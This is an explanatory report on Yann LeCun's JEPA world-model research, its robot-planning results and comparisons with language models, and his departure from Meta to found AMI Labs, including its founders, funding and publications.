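LeCun published an early remedy, contrastive training, in 1993. This method also shows the network pairs of inputs known to be different, such as a picture of a dog and one of a bus, and pushes their representations apart. An encoder that gives every input the same representation then scores badly. The drawback is the number of comparisons. A batch of 1,000 images contains almost 500,000 pairs, and doubling the batch roughly quadruples that number.

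VICReg, a later method from LeCun's group at FAIR, needs no pairs of different images. It measures how much each number in the representation varies across a batch and adds a penalty if the variation is too small, so constant outputs get the full penalty. An encoder could still avoid this penalty by computing one useful number and copying it 64 times, so VICReg adds a second penalty when two of the numbers tend to rise and fall together.

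*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) used another method. Its second encoder is a running average of earlier versions of the first, and training never directly adjusts it to make its output easier to predict. This works well in practice, but nobody fully understands why.

In November 2025, LeCun and Balestriero, a colleague at Brown University, offered a simpler solution in *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025). They first asked what shape the representations should form if each one is a point in space. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the best shape for tasks not known in advance is an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud that is dense in the middle and equally wide in every direction. The cloud looks like the same bell curve from any side.

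Their method, SIGReg, uses this last property. Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, but checking a bell curve is easy. SIGReg therefore draws many lines through the space in random directions and projects all the points onto each line. For each line it computes the penalty

T = ∫ w(t) |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt,

where φ(t) is the average of e^(ith) over the projected values h, and w(t) is a weight that keeps the integral finite. The term e^(−t²/2) is what φ(t) would be for a perfect bell curve. When all the points are the same, φ(t) has size 1 for every t, while the bell curve's value falls towards zero as t grows. The two never match, so the penalty is high and training moves away from collapse. The full loss is the prediction error plus λ times the average of T over all the lines. Developers have one main setting to choose, λ, and the code takes about 50 lines.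 With a simple classifier on top, a LeJEPA encoder recognised 79% of test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

A theorem guarantees that a cloud of points has the right shape if it looks right along every possible line, but in training SIGReg checks only a few hundred points at a time. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) built batches of 256 points that used only 48 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them to lower the penalty. All of them passed SIGReg's test for roundness, as did 90% of the batches that used only 32 dimensions. Checking more lines did not help, because with so few points even a perfectly round cloud looks uneven by chance. With 1,024 points, the test detected the 48-dimensional batches.

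Das and Chaudhari deliberately made these batches to fool the test, but training also lowers the penalty in any way it can. They also measured encoders trained with LeJEPA and found that these used far fewer dimensions than they had. SIGReg therefore rules out complete collapse better than partial collapse. Das and Chaudhari also question the round cloud as a goal, since the prediction error favours shorter representations for ambiguous images and a round cloud doesn't allow this. They criticise only this ingredient of LeJEPA, and their version with a replacement for SIGReg is still a JEPA. It matched the ImageNet accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants with less than a quarter of the training, and ended up 1.8 percentage points better.

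### How a world model chooses actions

To plan with a JEPA, a robot needs a picture of its goal, such as a cup standing on a plate. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into representations. The planner then makes up a sequence of arm movements, and the predictor works out, one movement after another, what the representation of the scene would become. The cost of the sequence is the distance between the last prediction and the representation of the goal:

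cost(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖predicted state after a₁, …, a_T − goal state‖.

The planner searches for the sequence with the lowest cost, usually with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refines random guesses. Suppose the gripper should move 10 centimetres to the left. The planner first tries hundreds of random movements in all directions, and the few with the lowest cost go roughly left. It draws the next guesses from around these, and after several rounds nearly all the guesses are close to 10 centimetres left. The robot makes only the first movement of the best sequence, then takes a new picture and plans again to correct for the model's errors.

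As LeCun points out, engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s, but they wrote the equations of motion themselves. In his proposal, the machine learns them from video.

### What V-JEPA 2 could do

FAIR's V-JEPA 2 was the first large test of the idea on real robots. Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, with no data about actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings paired with the arm's movements. These recordings included failed attempts and had no task labels.

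They tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Octo had trained on over a million recordings, and the team trained it further on the collection their own 62 hours came from. Each percentage below comes from 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
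|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

With 20 trials, a difference of five points means nothing, but most of the differences are much larger than that.

The team's comparison of V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video, directly tests LeCun's view about pixels. In one of the two laboratories, Cosmos reached the right position in 80% of trials and grasped the box in 20%, the same rate as V-JEPA 2. It never grasped the cup or picked up and placed anything. It also took four minutes to choose each movement, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, even though it considered only a tenth as many options. The team had adapted Cosmos for robot control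 themselves and knew of no earlier attempt to do so, so specialists might have got better results. But the difference in speed supports LeCun's claim that predicting every pixel wastes effort.

V-JEPA 2 had limits. The researchers had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked. To have the robot pick up and place an object, they gave it two intermediate pictures, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The planner looked only one movement ahead in the comparison with Cosmos, so people had done most of the long-range planning. Assran and colleagues explain that looking further is difficult because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, and the predictor's errors accumulate as it feeds its own predictions back in. LeCun found the same accumulation of errors in language models. The robot deals with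 it by checking the result and correcting, and this remedy weakens his argument against language models.

V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times what a four-year-old has seen, and still failed to grasp a cup in about a third of its trials. A lack of visual data therefore cannot be the only difference between machines and children.

### Results from 2026

In *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), LeCun and colleagues in Montreal and at NYU and Brown used SIGReg to build a much smaller world model. They trained the encoder and the predictor together, from raw pixels, on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Earlier attempts to train both together from pixels had needed up to seven loss terms to keep training stable. The model has 15 million weights and plans up to 48 times faster than one that uses a large ready-made encoder. However, its tests were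 simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into position on a flat surface.

Meta went on with the large version after LeCun had left. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, published by FAIR in October, trained predictors of up to 8 billion weights on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. They wanted to know whether JEPA world models improve predictably with size, as language models do. They found that the prediction error L depends on the amount of computation C used in training according to

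L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C),

where E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and A, α and γ are constants estimated from the data. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion weights predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models very closely. Abilities also appeared in a sensible order. Small models could move the arm to a position, larger ones could get around an obstacle, and only those trained with about 10^22 operations or more could push an object towards a target.

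This is encouraging for LeCun's programme because a company can now estimate how much better a larger model would perform. But the largest models are already close to E, the best performance their data allows. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress needs more varied robot recordings, not just bigger networks. Recordings that include a robot's actions are scarce compared with internet video, and RoboJEPA had 6,692 hours of them.

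Given only a picture of the final result, the 8-billion-parameter model used a real robot arm to grasp an object in 67% of trials, lift one in 50%, and pick one up and place it elsewhere in 27%. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a robot model built on a network that learned from pictures and language. It did worse at grasping (5%) and lifting (0%) but better at picking up and placing (53%), the hardest of the three tasks. The results are not directly comparable, since π0.5 received written instructions instead of a picture and had extra training on recordings from the same robot platform. Its poor results at lifting may simply reflect how rarely the word "lift" occurs in those recordings.

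*Slot-JEPA* (2026), which represents a scene as a set of objects instead of a grid of patches, has the highest success rate. On robot-arm tasks from the REALM benchmark, it succeeded 86.1% of the time, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of Meta's model. On tasks that involved placing an object, the rates were 76.7% and zero. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor raised its overall rate to 58.3%, so a good part of the weakness was in the predictor and not in what the encoder had learned from video.

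### What language models did in the meantime

By late 2026, systems built on language models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the 1970s. The conjecture concerns formulas that are easy to write down but take an enormous number of additions and multiplications to compute. Quanta Magazine reported both results in *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026).

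These results undercut several of LeCun's claims. A day of programming takes far more than 1,000 tokens, and a single wrong step can ruin a proof. If errors were independent and could not be corrected, systems like these would almost never succeed, so compounding errors do not impose a general limit on what language models can do. The results also count against his 2024 statement that such models "can't really reason" and "certainly can't plan", at least for problems that people can write down.

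LeCun also objected, reasonably at the time, that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token and so cannot think harder about a harder question. Reasoning models largely get around this by writing more tokens when a problem is difficult. In the same interview he predicted that many systems would learn to plan their answers within a few years, but that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of a language model. He was right that systems would gain this ability but mostly wrong about the blueprint, since reasoning models still write one token after another and the main change was in how developers train them.

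LeCun told Manyika in his defence that systems which produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs", because they search. The description is fair, and he had been asking for some kind of search, but this defence makes his claim much weaker. If only next-token predictors without search, tools or anything to check their work are a dead end, then companies like Meta had little reason to change course, since they were already adding all of these to their language models.

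His claims about the physical world have held up better. Programs and proofs consist of symbols, which a computer can check quickly and repeatedly. A robot carrying a glass must handle continuously varying positions and forces, and if it drops the glass, it cannot undo the mistake and try again. The 2026 robot results fit his view that this problem is hard and that skill with language does not solve it. They give less support to his view that JEPA is the answer, since π0.5 did better on one task and worse on two under different conditions.

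Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, considers LeCun's own methods unproven, though he has also argued for years that language models could not plan reliably by themselves. His judgment still seems right. JEPA models have beaten particular competitors at moving cups and blocks, but LeCun's standard is what a cat can do, and they are far from that. The design also lacks an important part. LeCun thinks a machine must plan at several levels, so that "go to Paris" becomes "go to the airport" and eventually a movement of the legs, but he said in 2024 that nobody knew how to train a system to find these levels for itself.

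Future systems may combine the two approaches. LeCun agreed with Fridman that a language model could make high-level plans, such as booking a flight, while a JEPA handled the movements. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos, and the combination set records for its size on several tests. LeCun worries about combining them too early because he thinks researchers who use language as a "crutch" will never find out how a machine can learn about the world without it, as animals do. That is a fairly good reason for a research lab to study JEPA by itself, but it would not persuade a company that needed a competitive assistant within the year.

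### Would such planners be safe?

LeCun also claims that machines of this kind would be safe by construction. Developers make a language model safer by training it on examples of good behaviour, and someone may always find a prompt that the examples did not cover. A planner could have guardrails built into the search itself. It would choose the actions that

minimise cost(ŝ_T), subject to G(ŝ_t) ≤ 0 at every step t,

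where ŝ_t is the predicted state after step t and G is a function that becomes positive when something unacceptable happens. For a kitchen robot, G might be positive whenever a hot pan comes within half a metre of a person. The planner would throw out every sequence that it expected to break this rule, whatever its user had asked for and however well the sequence served the task.

This is an advantage over training by example, because the rule applies every time the machine plans. But the guarantee covers only what the world model predicts, so it depends on both the rule and the model being right. Half a metre from a person is easy to define, but "do not harm anyone" is not. A developer would probably have to train another network to recognise harm, and that network would have the same gaps in its training that LeCun complains of in language models. The world model may also fail to predict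 that a child is about to run into the kitchen. A JEPA learns to ignore what it cannot predict, which is useful for details such as the movement of leaves but dangerous if it ignores a child's movements.

Searching through many plans makes the second problem worse. V-JEPA 2's planner evaluated 800 possible movements in each of ten rounds and kept those with the best predicted results. As with the private variants on LMArena, the best of many uncertain estimates tends to be too optimistic. A planner that compares enough plans may choose one that looks safe only because the model mispredicts its results.

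Some guardrails do not depend on the world model. Assran and colleagues limited the arm to movements of about 13 centimetres at a time because the model was unreliable for larger ones. The limit would hold even if every prediction were wrong, since it restricts the action regardless of what the model predicts. Such limits are useful but cover only a small part of what people mean by safety. *VLA-JEPA* (2026), for example, adds a JEPA world model to a robot that follows written instructions. On a real arm, the system rarely broke the arm's safety limits, while π0.5 often did, but it was more likely to pick up the wrong object.

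## How did LeCun leave, and what is AMI Labs?

LeCun left Meta to continue this research at his own company, AMI Labs. A newspaper reported the plan in November 2025. The name of the company's chief executive became public in December, its website went up in January 2026, and it announced a $1.03 billion funding round in March.

### From the first report to his last weeks at Meta

On 11 November 2025 the Financial Times reported that LeCun planned to leave Meta and start a company. He had told associates he would leave in the coming months and was already in early talks with investors, according to Edwards's (2025) summary, *Meta’s star AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to leave for own startup*.

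LeCun confirmed the report on 19 November, in a memo to colleagues and a post on Facebook. "I am planning to leave Meta after 12 years," he wrote in the post, which is quoted in Channels TV's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Leaving For Startup* (2025). He said he would stay until the end of the year and then create a startup to continue the AMI research programme he had pursued with colleagues at FAIR and NYU. He thanked Zuckerberg, Bosworth, Cox and Mike Schroepfer, the former chief technology officer who had asked him to join.

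LeCun remained a Meta employee for another six weeks. In that time he posted his account of who had built Llama and, on a podcast, criticised Meta's plans for FAIR. On 18 December he announced on LinkedIn that Alexandre LeBrun, the founder of the French health technology company Nabla, would be AMI Labs' chief executive.

By then he was also negotiating with investors, at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion, Fortune reported on 19 December. The Mainstream repeated a newspaper report that AMI Labs wanted to raise €500 million at a valuation of €3 billion (about $3.5 billion).

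### What launched in January 2026?

AMI Labs already had a name and a chief executive in December, but some people date its launch to January, possibly because its website appeared then. On the website, the company confirmed that it would build world models, which outsiders had until then mostly inferred from its name and LeCun's earlier work, according to TechCrunch's *Who’s behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ startup*.

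The company itself uses a later launch date, 10 March 2026, when it announced its funding and published a post headed *Official launch* (2026). Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) described the company that day as less than three months old, so it was probably formed in mid-December, while LeCun was still at Meta. The January "launch" was therefore the company's first public presentation of its aims. It had no product then, and still had none in the autumn.

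### Meta as a partner

LeCun wrote in his November post that Meta would be a partner of the new company. Neither side said much about the partnership, and a person familiar with Meta's plans told Bloomberg that the details were still being finalised. Particle's *Yann LeCun to Leave Meta and Launch Startup* reported that Meta would have access to the startup's innovations, on undisclosed terms. The Decoder added that Meta would not steer the project, and that LeCun expected the arrangement to take his research beyond Meta's own products.

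Meta did not invest in AMI Labs. Fortune reported in December that it would not, and the long list of backers that AMI Labs published in March does not include Meta. Without shares, Meta's influence depends on whatever contract the two companies have. "Access" could mean a licence on special terms, an early look at unpublished work, or just the right to buy.

In January LeCun told MIT Technology Review that Meta might be AMI Labs' first client. The Wikipedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* lists Nabla as the company's first official partner, which suggests a closer relationship than that of a client paying for what it uses.

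Meta may have little need for AMI Labs. LeCun expects the first uses of world models to be industrial, such as controlling factories and engines. He pointed out at a Paris conference that Meta has no such business, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). Meta has also continued its own JEPA research, including RoboJEPA. And if AMI Labs publishes its papers and code, Meta can use them without a contract.

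AMI Labs and Meta overlap most clearly in wearable devices. AMI Labs lists them among its target markets, and co-founder Pascale Fung has talked about wearable assistants that could guide someone through the Paris metro or help them make pastry, French Tech Journal reports. Zuckerberg wants Meta's glasses to do much the same. Meta could buy this technology or compete with it.

### Who runs the company

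The AMI Labs website lists seven founders. Cathay Capital's March press release, *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), gives the roles of six of them and leaves out Min Lin.

| Founder | Role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Executive chairman | Founder of FAIR |
| Alexandre LeBrun | Chief executive | Founder of several AI startups |
| Saining Xie | Chief science officer | Learning from images |
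| Pascale Fung | Chief research and innovation officer | Human-centred AI |
| Michael Rabbat | Vice-president of world models | World models |
| Laurent Solly | Chief operating officer | Running technology companies |
| Min Lin | Not stated | Not stated |

An executive chairman leads the board and works actively in the company, while the chief executive runs it day to day. The founders divided the roles this way so that LeCun could concentrate on research, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*. This suits LeCun, who had disliked running FAIR. Giving up management had cost him his formal power at Meta, but a board normally appoints the chief executive, so as chairman he should have more say over what AMI Labs keeps and cuts. He still lists NYU as an affiliation on his papers.

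LeBrun had worked under LeCun after Facebook bought his earlier startup, Wit.ai. His next company, Nabla, which LeCun advised, makes software that listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and writes the medical notes. Nabla's board supported LeBrun's move in exchange for "privileged access" to AMI Labs' world models, as quoted by TechCrunch, and LeBrun became Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist. AMI Labs' first partner was therefore a company chaired by its own chief executive, so the deal is weak evidence of outside demand.

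AMI Labs is headquartered in Paris and has offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. Many of the employees profiled by French Tech Journal came from Meta, including researchers who had worked on V-JEPA 2 and the Segment Anything models.

### A billion dollars

The round announced on 10 March 2026 raised $1.03 billion, or about €890 million. It valued AMI Labs at $3.5 billion before the new cash ("pre-money") and about $4.5 billion after it, so the investors received about 23% of the company if all the money bought new shares. The $3.5 billion valuation had hardly changed since December, but AMI Labs raised almost 80% more than the reported target of €500 million.

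Five investors led the round: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, which invests Jeff Bezos's money. Other backers include Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures, the French industrial group Marcel Dassault, Singapore's state investor Temasek, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web.

A billion dollars is a lot for a startup's first round, but Meta spent that much on buildings and equipment every three days in the third quarter of 2026. Spread over five years, the round comes to about $200 million a year for salaries and computers. AMI Labs cannot win by training bigger models than its competitors, which may be one reason its researchers write so much about using less computation.

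### What AMI Labs has published

AMI Labs promises "open publications and open source" on its website. "We think things move faster when they're open," LeBrun said in a statement quoted by Metavert, adding that the company benefits from having a community of researchers around it. LeCun had made the same argument for FAIR. AMI Labs has mostly kept its promise so far, though it shares credit for much of the work, including LeWorldModel, with universities.

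In August, Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026) presented *LeVJEPA*, a way to train a video encoder with less compute, and released the code and models. Three of the seven authors belong to AMI Labs, and the lead author works at the German Cancer Research Center. LeVJEPA cuts a 16-frame clip into 3,136 patches and discards 95% of them at random, so the encoder processes only about 157. Training then pushes the representation of a cropped view of the clip towards that of the full view, while SIGReg prevents collapse. Unlike V-JEPA 2, LeVJEPA doesn't need a second encoder or a predictor during training.

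The encoder's accuracy at recognising ImageNet photographs rose from 33.9% when it trained on every patch of each video to 47.6% when it trained on one patch in 20. Kuhn and colleagues think the random gaps add variation that keeps the encoder from relying on particular patches. When both trained on the same data for the same number of passes, LeVJEPA matched or beat V-JEPA 2 with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation. The data was a fairly small collection of clips labelled by action, so the comparison does not cover Meta's full model, which learned from far more video. LeVJEPA has no predictor that takes actions as input, so it can serve as the visual encoder of a world model but cannot plan by itself.

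The most ambitious paper so far came in October, when Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, took on planning at several levels, the part of LeCun's design that he said in 2024 nobody knew how to build. All five authors list AMI Labs as an affiliation. They stacked up to four world models, each of which moves twice as far into the future per step as the one below it. The top model searches for a rough plan that ends near the goal. Its next predicted state becomes a target for the model below, which looks for actions that minimise

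‖E(ŝ_low) − ŝ_high‖²,

where ŝ_high is the target, ŝ_low is the state that the lower model predicts its actions will produce, and E is the encoder that translates the lower model's representation into the upper model's. The process repeats down to the lowest model, which chooses the actual movements.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant" that has to walk through a maze. The ant reached its goal in 18% of trials with a single model and in 73% with three levels, which also used less computation. The upper levels had learned to represent where the ant was and leave out the exact position of its legs, which swing back and forth too quickly to predict far ahead. Leaving this out seems to help, since a version with the same longer steps but one shared representation at every level succeeded only about half as often.

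Zhang and colleagues also report the method's limits. Adding a fourth level did not help in the maze (63% versus 73%, a difference within the margin of error). Three levels did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to train them. When a simulated robot handled objects, the upper levels discarded little information because everything in those scenes changes at a similar speed. The researchers checked plans for real robots only against existing recordings, without running them on a robot.

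They also chose the number of levels and the length of each step, so the system does not yet discover the right levels itself. A large gap remains. If each level doubled the length of a step, a ten-hour trip to Paris would be 18 or 19 levels above a movement that takes a tenth of a second.

French Tech Journal lists other work, including a world model with sparser representations, an open platform for building and testing world models, and a robot planner that succeeded in 70% of pick-and-place tasks without additional training data. RoboJEPA had a 27% success rate on a task of that kind, but differences in the robots, objects and instructions could explain much of the gap.

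### Has the "baby" version arrived?

In a Financial Times interview published in early January 2026, LeCun forecast "baby" versions of his AI within 12 months, which leaves about a month. In an article carried by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, he said that AMI Labs already has prototypes with "some level of common sense". He seems to mean that they can detect impossible events in a video. If a ball vanishes in mid-air, the encoder's output for what follows differs greatly from the predictor's output, so the error jumps.

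Whether the forecast has come true depends on what LeCun meant by a baby version. If a small research model counts, H-JEPA qualifies, but so does V-JEPA 2, which was already planning the movements of real robot arms before he made the forecast. H-JEPA's several levels are an advance on V-JEPA 2, though mostly in simulation. If he meant a system that someone outside the laboratory could use for a practical job, AMI Labs has not shown one.

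### Plans and partners

AMI Labs wants to sell to industries where mistakes have serious consequences. Its website mentions industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. According to Wikipedia, AMI Labs plans to develop its models with companies that have a lot of data, and expects to have nothing to sell for around five years.

The company is much less open about products than about research. At a conference in September 2026, Rabbat said it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Even the head of Physicl, which supplies data to world-model companies, did not know exactly what those companies would use it for. Begeek's *World models* (2026) interprets the silence as a strategy, since a company that names its market too early gives competitors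 a chance to enter it first. This is plausible, but the company may also be quiet because it has not yet decided what to sell.

In October, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and its subsidiary Analog signed memoranda of understanding with AMI Labs on physical and industrial AI, according to TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026). Such memoranda usually record an intention to work together without committing anyone to buy anything.

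LeCun is also promoting a separate project, Tapestry, in which many countries would together train an open foundation model. Each participant would train a copy on its own data and send only the resulting weights to a central server, which would average them and send the result back for another round. He told the Paris conference that this could produce a better model than any closed one, because much valuable data is private and its owners will not hand it over. He presents Tapestry partly as a replacement for Llama, now that Meta has stepped back from it and the leading open models are Chinese.

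### Why fund research with no product?

Investors in a company like AMI Labs accept a high chance of losing everything for a small chance of a very large return. Suppose the company has a 5% chance of being worth $200 billion in ten years and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is then $10 billion, about 2.2 times what it was worth after the March round. That is a return of 8% a year, which is low for so much risk. If the chance is 10%, the return is 16% a year. (Both figures ignore later funding rounds, which would shrink the investors' share.) So the investment makes sense for someone who thinks LeCun has a 10% chance of being right, and much less sense for someone who thinks he has a 5% chance, though nobody can measure the chance precisely enough to tell which estimate is correct.

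With so little to measure, investors rely heavily on the people involved. Denis Barrier, chief executive of Cathay Innovation, had backed LeBrun at Nabla from its early days. In the press release, he said their first discussion of AMI Labs "wasn't a pitch" but a conversation between partners who trusted each other, and he praised LeCun's "scientific vision". Some other investors have more specific reasons to be interested. Nvidia sells the processors that world models run on, whoever builds them, and Toyota and Samsung make machines that might one day use such models.

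Other world-model companies have also raised money. General Intuition closed a $220 million round in 2026, French Tech Journal reports. The closest comparison to AMI Labs is World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, which has reached customers sooner. Its models generate images, video and three-dimensional scenes, and people can already use its Marble platform to create places to explore. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model, introduced in September, that produces up to a minute of video while letting the user control the camera.

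World Labs can show and sell this work early because film-makers and game designers can use a convincing picture even if the model behind it captures little physics. AMI Labs' models do not generate pictures and are useful only once they help a machine do something, so its investors will probably wait longer to find out whether they have bought anything of value.

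## Was the superintelligence push the reason LeCun left?

The push was probably the main reason LeCun left when he did. In April 2025 he was defending Meta's plans for his lab, and by September he was talking to colleagues about giving up his position there. Most of what changed for him in between came from the new organisation. Observers disagree about which of those changes mattered most, and he also had separate reasons to leave.

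### What LeCun has said

LeCun has explained his departure several times. He was still working for Meta when he wrote his memo of 19 November 2025, which The Edge Singapore quotes. Shortly before he left, he spoke to Heikkilä over a three-and-a-half-hour lunch in Paris for the Financial Times interview of January 2026, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*. In March, on the day AMI Labs announced its funding, eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* (2026) summarised what he had told WIRED. He discussed his departure again in May on a podcast hosted by a partner at the investment firm Redpoint, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), and again at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris.

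| Date | Occasion | What LeCun said |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Memo, in The Edge Singapore | Many uses of his research lie outside Meta's business |
| December 2025 | The Information Bottleneck podcast | Meta was pushing FAIR towards short projects, language models and fewer publications |
| January 2026 | Financial Times, interview by Heikkilä | Staying had become politically difficult; the new recruits believed only in language models; industrial uses did not interest Meta |
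| January 2026 | MIT Technology Review | He disagreed with some of Zuckerberg's decisions, such as closing the robotics group |
| March 2026 | WIRED, in eWeek | Meta had to catch up on language models, which did not interest him; he could work faster and more cheaply outside |
| May 2026 | Unsupervised Learning | He had no technical influence on Llama; research and products pull against each other at large labs |
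| June 2026 | VivaTech, in French Tech Journal | TBD Lab drew FAIR into short-term goals, and there was talk of restricting publications |

These statements are compatible, but their emphasis changed. In November LeCun wrote about what he could do elsewhere, and SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that day that he had not said publicly whether the turmoil at Meta had played a part in his departure. His complaints began on the December podcast and became sharper in the Financial Times.

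He had a motive for each version. In November he was still an employee and wanted Meta as a partner. By December he was raising money for a company founded on the view that language models are a dead end, so it helped him to describe Meta as having been taken in by them. Both versions may still be true, but evidence from before November, when nobody yet had a departure to explain, deserves more weight than the interviews.

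LeCun told Heikkilä that Zuckerberg liked his world-model research, but that the people hired for the superintelligence push were "completely LLM-pilled", slang for being total converts to language models. At VivaTech he again said that Zuckerberg and Bosworth had backed his work. This account is a little awkward, because Zuckerberg chose many of those hires himself and put Wang in charge of them. In the WIRED interview, as reported by eWeek, LeCun says more directly that Meta as a company "had to basically catch up with the industry on LLMs". Zuckerberg could easily have liked the research but cared more about catching up.

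Meta has said very little. A spokesperson confirmed in November that LeCun was leaving, and in January the company did not immediately respond when Benzinga asked about his criticism of Wang. The only reply from Zuckerberg comes from LeCun's account. LeCun told WIRED that when he said he could do the work "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta," Zuckerberg answered, "OK, we can work together." If LeCun remembers it correctly, Zuckerberg did not try very hard to keep him.

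### How much the leak explains

The Financial Times report of 11 November forced LeCun to go public, so the date of his announcement is poor evidence about his motives. He told Heikkilä that the story "basically pushed us to accelerate the calendar", referring to the new company's schedule. According to the same report, he had already told associates that he would leave and was talking to investors, so he had made the decision before the story appeared. Without the leak, he might have waited until early 2026 to announce it, six months or more after the reorganisation.

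The Next Web (2026) reports that LeCun told Zuckerberg in November, in Zuckerberg's office, but doesn't give the day, so he could have done so before or after the story appeared.

September is a more useful date, because LeCun reportedly "mused to colleagues" that month about quitting as FAIR's chief scientist. Huang and Weinberg published this in The Information in October, citing two people, before any news of a startup. The report doesn't show that he had decided to quit, and he could have given up the title and stayed at Meta. But it is independent of his later explanations, and it places his unhappiness less than three months after Zuckerberg created MSL.

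In April, by contrast, LeCun told Fortune (2025) that Joelle Pineau's departure was a "new beginning" for FAIR. He was still employed by Meta and speaking publicly about the lab he had founded, so he was unlikely to voice any doubts. But he also argued that another group now handled products, which left the lab free to work on AMI. An explanation for his departure has to account for what happened to that argument between April and September.

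### Did his new boss drive him out?

Many writers covering LeCun in November thought Meta had pushed him aside. The Wall Street Journal's *He's Been Right About AI for 40 Years* (2025), published three days after the leak, called him the "odd man out" and said he had been "increasingly sidelined". SiliconANGLE said on the day of the leak that he now reported to Wang and might have become frustrated with a chaotic workplace, where some new researchers had stayed only months. A week later, it repeated a Bloomberg report that he had "clashed with others internally".

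Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years, put this view most strongly. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, published in January 2026, he wrote that "by sidelining LeCun, Zuck and Wang made it impossible for LeCun to stay", and that Wang, known for a data company and not for any technical vision, had no business telling LeCun what to think.

The dates fit this explanation well. Wang became LeCun's manager at the end of June, and Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of MSL in late July. By September LeCun was thinking about resigning, partly because of Zhao's appointment, according to The Decoder. Zhao was apparently not the first candidate for such a post, since Quartz reported during the hiring campaign that a senior OpenAI researcher had turned down Meta's offer of the role of chief scientist. LeCun had held that title at Meta since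 2018, so he probably minded Meta offering it to others.

LeCun has mostly denied that he minded having Wang as his manager. When Heikkilä asked about it, he replied that he was used to young colleagues, since the average Facebook engineer had once been 27 and he was twice that age. She pointed out that those engineers had not been telling him what to do, and he said that Wang wasn't either. This is a believable account of his daily work, but few 65-year-olds would tell a newspaper that they had left because of a 28-year-old boss. He also made a point of criticising Wang's inexperience, so he clearly objected to something about the arrangement.

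LeCun stayed for more than four months before confirming that he would leave, even though he had a professorship at NYU to return to. The delay is weak evidence about whether he found the superintelligence push unbearable, because someone who wants to take a research programme and several colleagues into a new company needs months to prepare.

Marcus's word "impossible" is too strong. Wang did not dismiss LeCun and, by LeCun's own account, did not direct his research. Marcus had no inside knowledge and was reacting to the Financial Times interview. He also has reasons to be biased both for and against LeCun. He shares LeCun's doubts about language models, which makes the story of a scientist punished for those doubts attractive to him. But he has quarrelled with LeCun for years and counts himself among nearly a dozen researchers whose work LeCun failed to acknowledge. That he sided with LeCun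 despite disliking him makes his view slightly more credible.

Wang's remarks suggest that the personal quarrel was milder than the headlines made it sound. Business Insider's *Alexandr Wang wants AI's feuding leaders to take a chill pill* (2026) reports that he told the Core Memory podcast he had met LeCun in India a few weeks after the criticism, and that LeCun later congratulated MSL on Muse Spark. "Yann is a notable, very outspoken person," Wang said, adding that everyone always knows what LeCun is thinking. This is only Wang's account, since LeCun did not respond to Business Insider.

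### An old disagreement

In *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, a Bloomberg Opinion column published the day after the leak, Parmy Olson (2025) blamed the scientific dispute for LeCun's departure. She wrote that a leading scientist who thinks the industry is chasing the wrong breakthrough "probably won't last long at a company desperate to catch up with the herd".

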